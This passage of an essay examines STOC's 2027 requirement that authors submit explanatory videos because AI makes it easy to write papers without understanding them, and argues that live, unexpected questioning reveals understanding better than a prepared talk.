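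False accounts also make a speaker harder to rely on. Someone who adds 36 and 59 by carrying, but forgets to carry, will get 85. A speaker who combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit could also get 105 if the estimate is too high. A teacher who believed the speaker's claim to have carried would not know to watch for that mistake.

### The STOC videos

People now present work that they may not have produced themselves. The program committee of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding the problem or the area. The committee worries that such authors will give talks at the conference and be unable to answer basic questions, so for 2027 it requires a video of an author explaining each paper.

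In its *Author Video Instructions*, STOC asks for a 20- to 30-minute video on the results, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. At least one author must appear in the video and give the talk personally, but authors may use AI to prepare the slides and organize the presentation. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

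A prepared talk is weak evidence of understanding, for the same reason that Ion's recitation is. An author could ask a model for a script, rehearse it for a week and deliver it well. A 25-minute script is also much shorter than the *Iliad*. Presenting well is a skill in itself. In *The STOC Video*, Huiberts (2026) describes spending half a week on a video for an earlier STOC, with animations and appearances by the other authors. STOC tells reviewers to ignore production quality, but they may find a confident manner harder to ignore.

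The rule could still do some good, because preparing an explanation can show people how little they understand. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets, then to write out how the devices worked and rate themselves again. The second ratings were lower. The drop was much smaller, or absent, when people recounted the plot of a film, so the effect seems strongest for explanations of how something works. Explaining a proof is more like explaining a device than recounting a plot. An author who finds a gap while preparing the talk has time to fill it before the deadline, or to withdraw the paper.

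The videos may also discourage people from submitting papers they have barely read, but STOC still lists 1,665 papers this year, more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee expected. At 25 minutes each, the videos would last nearly 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members if only one member watched each video.

Live questions are harder to prepare for, because the author doesn't know what the questioner will ask, and each question can depend on the last answer. This is why Socrates puts off Ion's display and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, insists on give-and-take instead. The committee mentions asking why the authors study the problem and what the natural next steps are, but a model could supply good answers to both in advance. Picking a step in the proof and asking what goes wrong without one of the assumptions would be more revealing.

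Suppose a good prepared talk leaves a reviewer 60% confident that the author understands the paper, as in the earlier example of a person who has memorized commentaries. The reviewer then asks unexpected questions, which authors who understand their paper answer well 85% of the time and those who don't, 30% of the time. One good answer would raise the reviewer's confidence to about 81%, and a second, if it were independent of the first, to about 92%. One bad answer would lower it from 60% to about 24%.

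Live questioning favors people who think quickly and speak English easily, and a nervous author may fail to explain a proof that took her two years to find. On a video call, an author could also read out answers from a model, much as Block's Jones passes on the moves of two grandmasters. The questioner can reduce these problems by allowing time to think, providing a whiteboard and meeting in person.

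Audiences at STOC will ask questions of this kind, but only after the papers have been chosen. According to the call for papers, authors will get a decision by February 1, 2027, and will present in Atlanta in June.
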